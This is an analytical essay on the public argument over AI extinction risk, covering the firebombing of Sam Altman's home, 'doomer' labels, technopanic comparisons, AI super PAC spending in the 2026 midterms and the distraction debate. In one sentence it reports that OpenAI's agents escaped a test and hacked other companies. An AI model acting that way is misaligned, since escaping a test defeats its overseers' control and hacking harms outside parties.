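Loose claims about experts can do similar harm. PauseAI quotes Stuart Russell as saying that "most experts" put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 per cent if companies build superintelligence. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave 5 per cent. That question did not assume superintelligence, so both figures could be right. But the survey does not establish Russell's claim, and a sceptic who looks it up may stop listening.

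The gravest fear is that someone will conclude that violence is justified. Early on 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested* (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, who is also accused of going to OpenAI's headquarters, trying to break its glass doors with a chair and threatening to burn the building down. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) gives fear of extinction as the likely motive. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about Moreno-Gama's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

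Two days after the Molotov attack on Sam Altman's home, someone fired a gun nearby, and police arrested two more people. The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) reports that Altman responded with a blog post asking for calmer language about AI.

Campaign groups condemned the attack at once. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no role in the group and attended none of its events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found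 ambiguous. He had also joined Stop AI's forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after being firmly told that it would.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, blames the rhetoric. She told Goldman that when prominent figures insist extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if an anxious young follower turns to extreme action. She also pointed to November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to kill people at the company's offices. Stop AI says it removed both of its founders that year. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring peaceful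 critics can breed resentment.

PauseAI goes further and argues that organised movements prevent violence, because without them frightened people would act alone. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise wants to "give people something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but the case is little evidence for it, since the accused man had found both groups. Stop AI's firm answer also shows a difficulty for moderators. Banning violent talk protects a group and its other members, but it may end the group's contact with the person who most needs someone to argue with him.

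Weiss-Blatt's argument also has a gap. A true warning can still drive an unstable person to violence, so the attack doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. But it does give campaigners a reason to choose their words carefully, because someone who believes that death is certain and near may feel they have nothing to lose. The campaigners who speak most bluntly have the most reason to explain, whenever they warn people, that attacking one executive would not stop the other companies and would make the treaty they want harder to win.

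## How the alarm is played down

People who think the public worries too much about AI catastrophe can answer the argument for worrying by showing that one of its steps is false or unlikely. They can also discredit the person making the argument, or change the subject to something else that matters, such as jobs or China. Speakers often do all three within a few sentences, but only the first gives a reason to think the danger is small.

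### Answering the argument

The objections of LeCun, Thorstad, and Narayanan and Kapoor are answers in this sense. So is most of *Are AI existential risks real*, an essay that Brookings, a Washington think tank, published in July 2025. The essay accepts that a superintelligent system with a badly chosen goal might fight people for resources and would probably win. Its reassurance is about timing, and it cites a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. It also finds "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. It concludes that policymakers had plenty of time and should spend most of it on more urgent harms.

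Later events have made the Brookings essay's reassurance less convincing. A year after it was published, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked other companies, and by November 2026 Amodei wanted a law to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Neither fact proves that superintelligence is near, but Brookings had conceded most of the rest of the argument, so its reassurance weakens as AI improves. Brookings also discloses that Meta is one of its donors, which is relevant but not enough reason to reject the essay.

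Pointing to AI's benefits does not address whether AI is dangerous. In August 2025 a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, warned of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and to keep American workers from sharing in the gains, Fortune (2025) reported. Andreessen makes a similar argument when he claims that any slowdown will cause deaths. If they are right, delay does harm, and anyone proposing it should take that harm into account. But a drug's benefits are a reason to take it despite its side effects, not evidence that it has none, and the same is true of AI's benefits and risks.

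### Discrediting the speaker

Critics usually call people who warn of existential risk from AI "doomers". In January 2026 Vlasto used the word against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. He said Bores was pushing legislation "to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters" (City & State, 2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI and crypto czar, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI. In April 2026 the Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed "doomers" and their rhetoric for the firebombing of Altman's home.

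Andreessen went further in June 2023, when he wrote that "AI risk" had "developed into a cult" and that the field's researchers "are paid to be doomers". "Science fiction" is a milder label that criticizes the claim rather than the person. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote in February 2025 that AI policy should rest on "science, not science fiction". This was a reasonable request for governments to look at what AI systems can actually do. When others use the phrase without that explanation, it mainly suggests that people's worries come from films.

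A speaker's motives matter when listeners rely on the speaker's authority. The one-sentence statement of 2023 offered little besides its signatures, so it was fair to ask who had signed it and what they stood to gain. But the strength of Carlsmith's six premises doesn't depend on who wrote them. The label also hides how much worried people disagree about policy.

The worried side does this too, in remarks that don't help voters judge whether AI is dangerous. In a pro-Bores commercial shown during a televised debate in the New York race, a robotic voice introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors" (Fortune, 2026). *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Leading the Future as the child of "an unholy matrimony between big tech and the darkest corners" of Washington.

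### Changing the topic

In November 2023 Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept safety high on the agenda. France called the next one, in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the delegates he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but to talk about AI opportunity. Brookings, which welcomed the change, says policymakers in Paris "moved away from a focus on existential risks".

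Governments have many legitimate interests in AI, so the Paris summit's wider agenda does not prove that anyone wanted to suppress discussion of existential risk. The first International AI Safety Report, which discussed loss of control, came out shortly before the summit so that delegates could use it. But the wider agenda did not show that the concerns of 2023 were mistaken, and neither did anything that happened between the Seoul and Paris summits.

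Appeals to the race with China are harder to classify, because they can either answer the alarm or change the subject. Leading the Future promised at its launch to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". This argument has force against a proposal that the United States pause alone, since even MIRI's treaty drafters expect that a Chinese company would soon catch up. It does not answer the claim that nobody can control a superintelligence, because an uncontrollable system would be no safer if it were American. Amodei fears a Chinese lead but still wants to slow down.

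The China argument has also reached people who never read about AI policy. Build American AI, a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future, runs issue advertising and does not have to name its donors, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explains. WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* (May 2026) found that the group had paid for an Instagram video by Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million followers. Strahle posed before an American flag and called for investment in "American-made AI". She labelled the post an advertisement but did not say who had paid. The campaign reportedly encouraged influencers to describe China's progress as a risk to American jobs, privacy and security, according to International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Messages like these give people something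 else to fear instead of reassuring them.

### The "technopanic" argument

Comparing AI with past scares can be a real argument, and it deserves a closer look than the labels. In Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a technopanic means "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. In its simplest form the argument runs:

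1. Earlier alarms about new technologies proved overblown.
2. The alarm about AI resembles them.
3. People should therefore discount it.

In 2023, Andreessen made the sweeping claim that "every new technology that matters", from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues are more careful. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many critics argue soberly, but they complain that scare tactics crowd out such criticism and push lawmakers towards rules that could stifle useful inventions.

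Good examples support the first premise. In 1954 the US Senate held hearings on whether comic books were turning children into delinquents. In 2008 two men went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider has since run for years without doing so. In AI, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because of the harm people might do with it, then released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

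Other alarms were right. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. Manufacturers kept selling it, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The chairman of DuPont, a leading manufacturer, reportedly called the theory "a science fiction tale". In 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out, and the worst of the damage never happened.

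A warning that people act on can look overblown afterwards. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the millennium bug, which might have made computers misread the year 2000, and very little went wrong. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster, because some countries that did far less also had few problems.

Nobody has a complete list of technological alarms, so nobody can work out how often they are false, and silly panics are easy to find for anyone looking for them. If an alarm about human extinction proved right, nobody would be left to record it. People would therefore see no extinction in the record so far whether the danger was small or had not arrived yet.

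Whether alarm about AI resembles past technopanics depends on what counts as resemblance. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list four signs of technopanic in writing: quasi-religious language about godlike machines, constant references to films like *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and no mention of those controls' drawbacks. One of their examples is Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time*, in which he said that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

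Overheated language is a fair reason to doubt a writer's judgement. Demands for drastic controls are a weaker reason, because anyone who sincerely believed, rightly or wrongly, that everyone might die would make them. Silence about drawbacks is the best test of the four, and the draft treaty from Yudkowsky's own institute does fairly well on it because it includes a frank account of its drawbacks.

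The comic-book scare came largely from people outside the comics industry, while many of the warnings about AI come from people who build it. Builders can also be wrong, as the warnings about GPT-2 showed.

Even if 19 out of 20 past alarms about technology were false, that record alone would give a new alarm a 5 per cent chance of being true, the same as the median answer that AI researchers gave AI Impacts. The technopanic argument is therefore a good reason to question anyone who is certain of doom, but not to ignore the subject, because a 5 per cent chance of losing everything would still be a very large risk.

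### Industry money in the 2026 midterms

Much of the organised effort went into the US congressional elections of November 2026 through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising for or against candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that would override state laws. The Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025) said that the network's backers hoped to "quash a philosophical debate" about whether AI could overpower humanity.

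Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced $125 million of an AI super PAC's funding to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The super PAC passes money to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans.

AI money also funded the opposition, with Anthropic giving $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit whose network of super PACs supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the use of its gift for elections, although its chief executive gave $1 million of his own. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The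 Leading the Future network accounted for $37.6 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from the writer Molly White's spending tracker.

Very little of this money seems to have gone on arguing either side of the debate about existential risk. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates likewise ran ads for and against Trump, depending on the audience. ArcaMax had reported in June that both networks largely avoided ads about AI.

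Even the fight over Bores, which his safety law prompted, was often about something else. Think Big called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests in a commercial. His campaign said the network also sent glossy mailings to people who had never heard the word "doomer" and "would not like it if they had". If this partisan account is accurate, the mailings gave voters the label without the argument.

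In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White says she thinks a main purpose of the spending was to warn other candidates who might support strict regulation, and that the winning side would use its victories "as sort of a threat". An ad can serve that purpose without mentioning AI, as long as it makes a politician lose an election and other politicians know why.

The campaign was not a very convincing threat. Bores lost the June primary, but his supporters had outspent Leading the Future by about two to one. Stan gives $15 million for him and $8.1 million against, while Fortune (2026) puts the support at $19 million. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Shortly before the general election, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct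 spending had gone to contested races in that election. Leading the Future's largest outlay on such a race, $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, failed to get her elected. In October Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

White (2026) warns in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the success rates crypto and AI super PACs advertise are inflated by races their candidates were always going to win. In competitive races, most of their money went to candidates who lost, though crypto accounts for well over half of the combined total.

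These defeats are weak evidence of what voters think about extinction. Democrats did well generally, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, emphasises anger about data centres. Rick Claypool of the campaign-finance watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and unwanted AI systems that might "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". With these complaints mixed together, nobody can tell how many votes the fear of extinction changed.

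### Does reassurance change minds?

Attempts to play down the danger have not visibly lowered public concern. YouGov recorded a fall in concern after April 2023, but this came before the Paris summit and before Leading the Future existed, so the industry's campaign is unlikely to have caused it. Concern had mostly recovered by June 2025, though it might have risen further without the reassurance.

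The recent split between liberals and conservatives is more suggestive. Liberals' concern rose while conservatives' held steady. Trump's reassurance may explain the difference, but no poll shows what conservatives would have thought without it.

The closest thing to an experiment is YouGov's second poll of 2023, in which adding the critics' reply hardly changed support for a six-month pause. In the Fox News poll, most voters still preferred caution despite the China argument. Both results concern policy, and a sentence in a questionnaire is much less persuasive than months of advertising or a statement from a trusted politician.

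No experiment appears to have tested whether the word "doomer", or a reminder of past panics, makes people think extinction less likely. The effect on politicians is just as uncertain. If White is right about the purpose of the spending, success would mean that politicians didn't introduce bills or give speeches they otherwise would have, and researchers would struggle to count those.

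## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some of the AI industry's fiercest critics think that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms that AI does now. This distraction argument is about the effect of the warnings, so people can make it without showing that AI could never take control.

### The complaint

In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied within days to the letter calling for a six-month pause. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media. But they said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wrote that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse."

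They also objected to the letter's language, because talking about AI as a powerful mind may lead people to blame the machine for harm that a company chose to risk. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that nations that imagine an all-powerful machine will compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that talk of doomsday lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the debate. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies AI's social consequences, told Nature that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

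Critics still argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that when the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared in May 2023, Bender wrote that "AI bros" were screaming "Look a monster!" to distract people from their own practices. Bender made a similar case to the BBC three years later, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast from the same month, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised Senator Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat. Bender accuses companies of distracting people on purpose, but a sincere warning could equally draw attention away from other concerns.

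### Four supposed effects

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

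The argument's second step is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it displaces anything. They find the argument largely unsupported. Their replies deserve some scrutiny because one co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru and her co-authors criticized.

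Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT had come out in late 2022, before the famous warnings, and its success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that extra investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones, but they don't show that it did.

Gebru has since given a better example of hype displacing something useful. In an interview with the AI Now Institute before the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, she said that after Meta announced a single model for translating 200 languages, 55 of them African, potential investors told small African language-technology companies to close, saying Facebook had solved the problem. Gebru attributes this to the industry's ambition to build a "machine god". But the investors were reacting to a boast about translation and would have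 reacted the same way if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

Executives are prominent in AI policy, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that many academics and members of civil society also signed the 2023 statement. They note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy discussions about their own products, usually by playing down the risks. This history is a good reason to doubt that extinction talk gave technology executives their influence. The point about signatories is a weaker answer to Kak, because adding academics does not bring in the artists, gig workers and content moderators whom Gebru and colleagues wanted people to hear.

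There is little evidence on how companies steer debate. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased and inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. These examples show that companies respond to embarrassing present harms and may try to suppress warnings of every kind. But a company could do both and still prefer to talk about the distant future. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such talk could distract people if it was very abstract and dismissed current harms.

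Their reconstruction also leaves out Gebru's complaint about blame. Newspapers could write more than ever about the harm AI does and still describe it as something the machine did by itself. Measuring how much attention each risk receives would not detect that problem.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the argument's effect on individuals. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. They preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

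Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. One read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

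In the first study, participants then rated only what AI was capable of causing, but the question mixed capability with likelihood. In the second, Hoes and Gilardi therefore asked separately how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The third study measured capability, likelihood and impact.

The table gives the estimated effect of reading the catastrophic headlines. A positive number means that ratings rose. The P value is roughly how often chance would produce an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they were testing 69 hypotheses, and a few would probably look significant by luck.

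| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
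| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, though only one of these is significant after adjustment.

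The exception is the rated impact of present harms in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points, as it would if people were being distracted. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of just one, so it was probably a fluke. Still, the title's "do not distract" is a stronger claim than the article's conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

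In the third study, people in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. They also rated the two about equal in impact, which suggests they may not have been thinking of human extinction.

People in these experiments read five headlines and answered at once, so the results don't show what months of alarming coverage would do. A more serious limitation is that the experiments measured worry, which is not limited in the way that news space and funding are. Someone who becomes more afraid of a takeover can remain just as angry about biased hiring software, but an editor has only one front page and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about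 AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far when it cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

### Money, researchers and legislative time

Campaigners against present harms continued to attract funding when extinction became news. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that looked at grants, among other things. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. This was almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Funding for Gebru's research institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced plans to give more than $200 million to work on present harms.

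The same analysis used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. It found slightly less interest in copyright, more in the Algorithmic Justice League and no clear effect on most other topics. The estimates depend on a very simple model of what causes people to search. ChatGPT was also drawing attention to everything about AI in 2023, and critics of present harms might have gained even more if nobody had been talking about extinction. So the figures rule out a collapse in support for these critics, but their share of the growing attention to AI may still have shrunk.

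Neither AI safety nor AI ethics dominates research in the two fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 44.6 per cent as purely about safety and 45.9 per cent as purely about ethics. More authors wrote only about safety (9,634) than only about ethics (7,264). But "safety" here includes ordinary work on reliability, so research on extinction must be a smaller share. The two fields together produced only about 6 per cent of all papers at those conferences, so if ethics is short of researchers, far more of them have gone into other AI research than into safety.

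The two fields rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined another 3,555 papers and found that 95.4 per cent did not engage with the other field. They describe the two as competing for scarce attention and funding. Their data cannot show which field gained more of either, partly because they deliberately collected roughly equal numbers of papers from each, and partly because published papers don't record the grants that researchers failed to get.

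The best evidence on lawmakers' attention comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. Only 38 mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, and ten of those described measures against it in detail. Discrimination was mentioned in 87, fraud and manipulation in 160, and privacy in 184. More documents mentioned dangerous capabilities (123) or cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (112) than AI pursuing its own goals, but those categories cover many harms other than extinction.

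Some of the harms that worry Gebru and her co-authors do get little attention. Of the 684 documents in the collection, only 36 mentioned inequality and worse jobs, and 21 mentioned the concentration of power, just one of them in detail. But the 38 documents on AI's own goals are unlikely to have crowded these subjects out. Hung and colleagues suggest that lawmakers neglect such harms because people disagree about what would be fair and because it is often unclear who is responsible.

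The counts are rough. An AI model classified the documents, and the MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the results, warns that the model tends to overstate their coverage of a risk. Mentions are also a poor measure of how much time legislators spend on a subject. The collection ends before the alarms of summer 2026 and Sanders's ban bill, so the balance may have changed since.

### A test in California

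In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. He said the bill could burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation. He also objected that it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might prove just as disruptive.

The deepfake bills became law, while the catastrophe bill was vetoed. The reverse should have happened if talk of extinction pushed present harms off the agenda. Legislators did spend time on the vetoed bill, and nobody knows what else they would have done with that time.

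The reverse explanation, that present harms drew attention away from catastrophe, fits only slightly better. Newsom used other risks as an argument against the bill, but he also considered the industry's interests, and a year later he signed an AI safety law, Senate Bill 53. California's lawmakers could evidently deal with both subjects, and concern for the state's AI companies was a more obvious obstacle to regulation than competition between risks. However, deepfakes are unusually easy to legislate against because they have visible victims and few defenders, so the case offers less reassurance about the exploitation of workers.

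The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered AI's effects on society. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings tend to concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits deal with warming rather than local air pollution. That is reasonable, but AI companies also use data and labour from many countries, so present harms needed international attention too. The emphasis on global dangers had faded by the Paris summit 15 months later.

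### The complaint in reverse

People who fear extinction can also complain that present harms distract from it. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It did accept that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. The committee used the distraction argument as a reason to spend less time on extinction. But politicians may also ignore extinction because they don't believe in it, rather than because present harms have displaced it. The low count in federal documents could reflect either cause.

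The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that Nature's editors overlooked a basic rule of safety: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he wants the risk from species-threatening AI to be no higher. By that standard, Nature would need very strong evidence to dismiss the danger, and Price calls its dismissal "little short of reckless".

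His reply shows that the word "distraction" assumes extinction deserves less attention than it gets. If AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, moving some money from present harms to preventing that could be the right decision. If the chance is negligible, money spent on prevention is wasted even if none of it was taken from work on present harms. Evidence about displacement cannot settle which is true. Price's rule doesn't determine how to divide a budget either, though he thinks considering near and distant risks together would waste less of it.

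The critics also have a point about fairness that his rule does not address. Extinction would harm everyone, but present harms fall mostly on people with little say over how AI develops. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich countries' focus on extinction can hide suffering in poorer ones, and cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models.

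Some measures would help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics researchers share concerns about transparency and inadequate governance. The disclosure rules that Gebru and her co-authors want would also help a regulator who feared an AI takeover. Sanders's data-centre bill covers both concerns, although Bender and Hanna criticised him for his interest in extinction.

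Other measures would help with only present harms or only extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which could make today's products fairer but might do nothing to stop a more capable system from seeking power. MIRI's proposed limit on computing power would not change biased systems already in use. When money or legislative time is short, people who agree about disclosure will still have to choose between measures like these.

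## Do AI companies gain from warning about their own products?

Bender's charge that companies shout about monsters on purpose is part of a wider suspicion that they warn of catastrophe because they benefit from doing so. This self-interest argument could be right even if talk of extinction distracted nobody. People often shorten it to "it's just marketing", which doesn't distinguish between three possible benefits. Warnings may advertise a product's power to customers and investors. They may lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow and small rivals can't, a form of regulatory capture. They may also make one company look more responsible than its competitors.

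These benefits are hard to reconcile. Critics in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026) think fear raises share prices and encourages the idea that regulators must stand aside. Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, thinks the companies are using the same fear to bring regulators in. Trump asked why industry leaders would want rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If any result of a warning counts as its motive, no evidence could count against the claim that companies issue warnings for their own gain, so each version of that claim needs to be tested separately.

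| Supposed benefit | What to expect if companies warn to get it | What to expect if they mean what they say |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Outside tests show that they exaggerate, and they go quiet where a warning could cost them sales | Outside tests roughly bear them out, and they give up some sales |
| Rules that hurt rivals | They back rules with high fixed costs for everyone and fight rules aimed at themselves | They accept rules that fall mainly on themselves and spare small firms |
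| Reputation | They publicise impressive dangers and are slow to admit embarrassing failures | They admit failures promptly and keep promises that cost them money |

A sincere speaker can still profit, so much of the evidence fits both columns to some degree.

### Warnings as advertisements

Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy". Warning that a machine might outwit humanity implies that it is presumably also capable of routine work such as managing a company's accounts. In his BBC article, Thomas Germain observes that McDonald's never announces a burger too delicious to sell ethically. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares the warnings to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase that the engineer Gene Amdahl coined in the 1970s for aggressive selling in the computer industry. The comparison is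 loose, because the salespeople Amdahl complained about made customers afraid of a rival's machines, while AI companies are warning about their own.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which Prospect published in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argues that Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men who create things nobody else can understand. If AI is dangerous because its makers are geniuses, warning about it also flatters them. Interviewers who assume that the people building AI know best then fail to ask where the claims came from. Ball says the companies' leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He does not accuse the companies of lying, so proof that their leaders are sincere would not refute him.

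Ball is right that being good at building AI models doesn't make someone good at forecasting human extinction. His claim that the industry imposed the story is weaker, and his own examples count against it. He mentions the warnings of Stephen Hawking and of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, neither of which came from a company selling a chatbot. Germain recalls that in 2015, before co-founding OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably bring about the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. So the companies did not invent the fear to sell their products, though they could have found a use for it later. Altman's remark suggests that he saw both the danger and the business opportunity from the start.

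Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is a better test, because outsiders could check some of what the company said. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available because it was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected organisations, mainly large technology companies, so that they could repair their software first. Sceptics saw this as a publicity stunt. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes an expert who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden" by praising a model that outsiders could not evaluate. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks and had gone on sale without causing a disaster.

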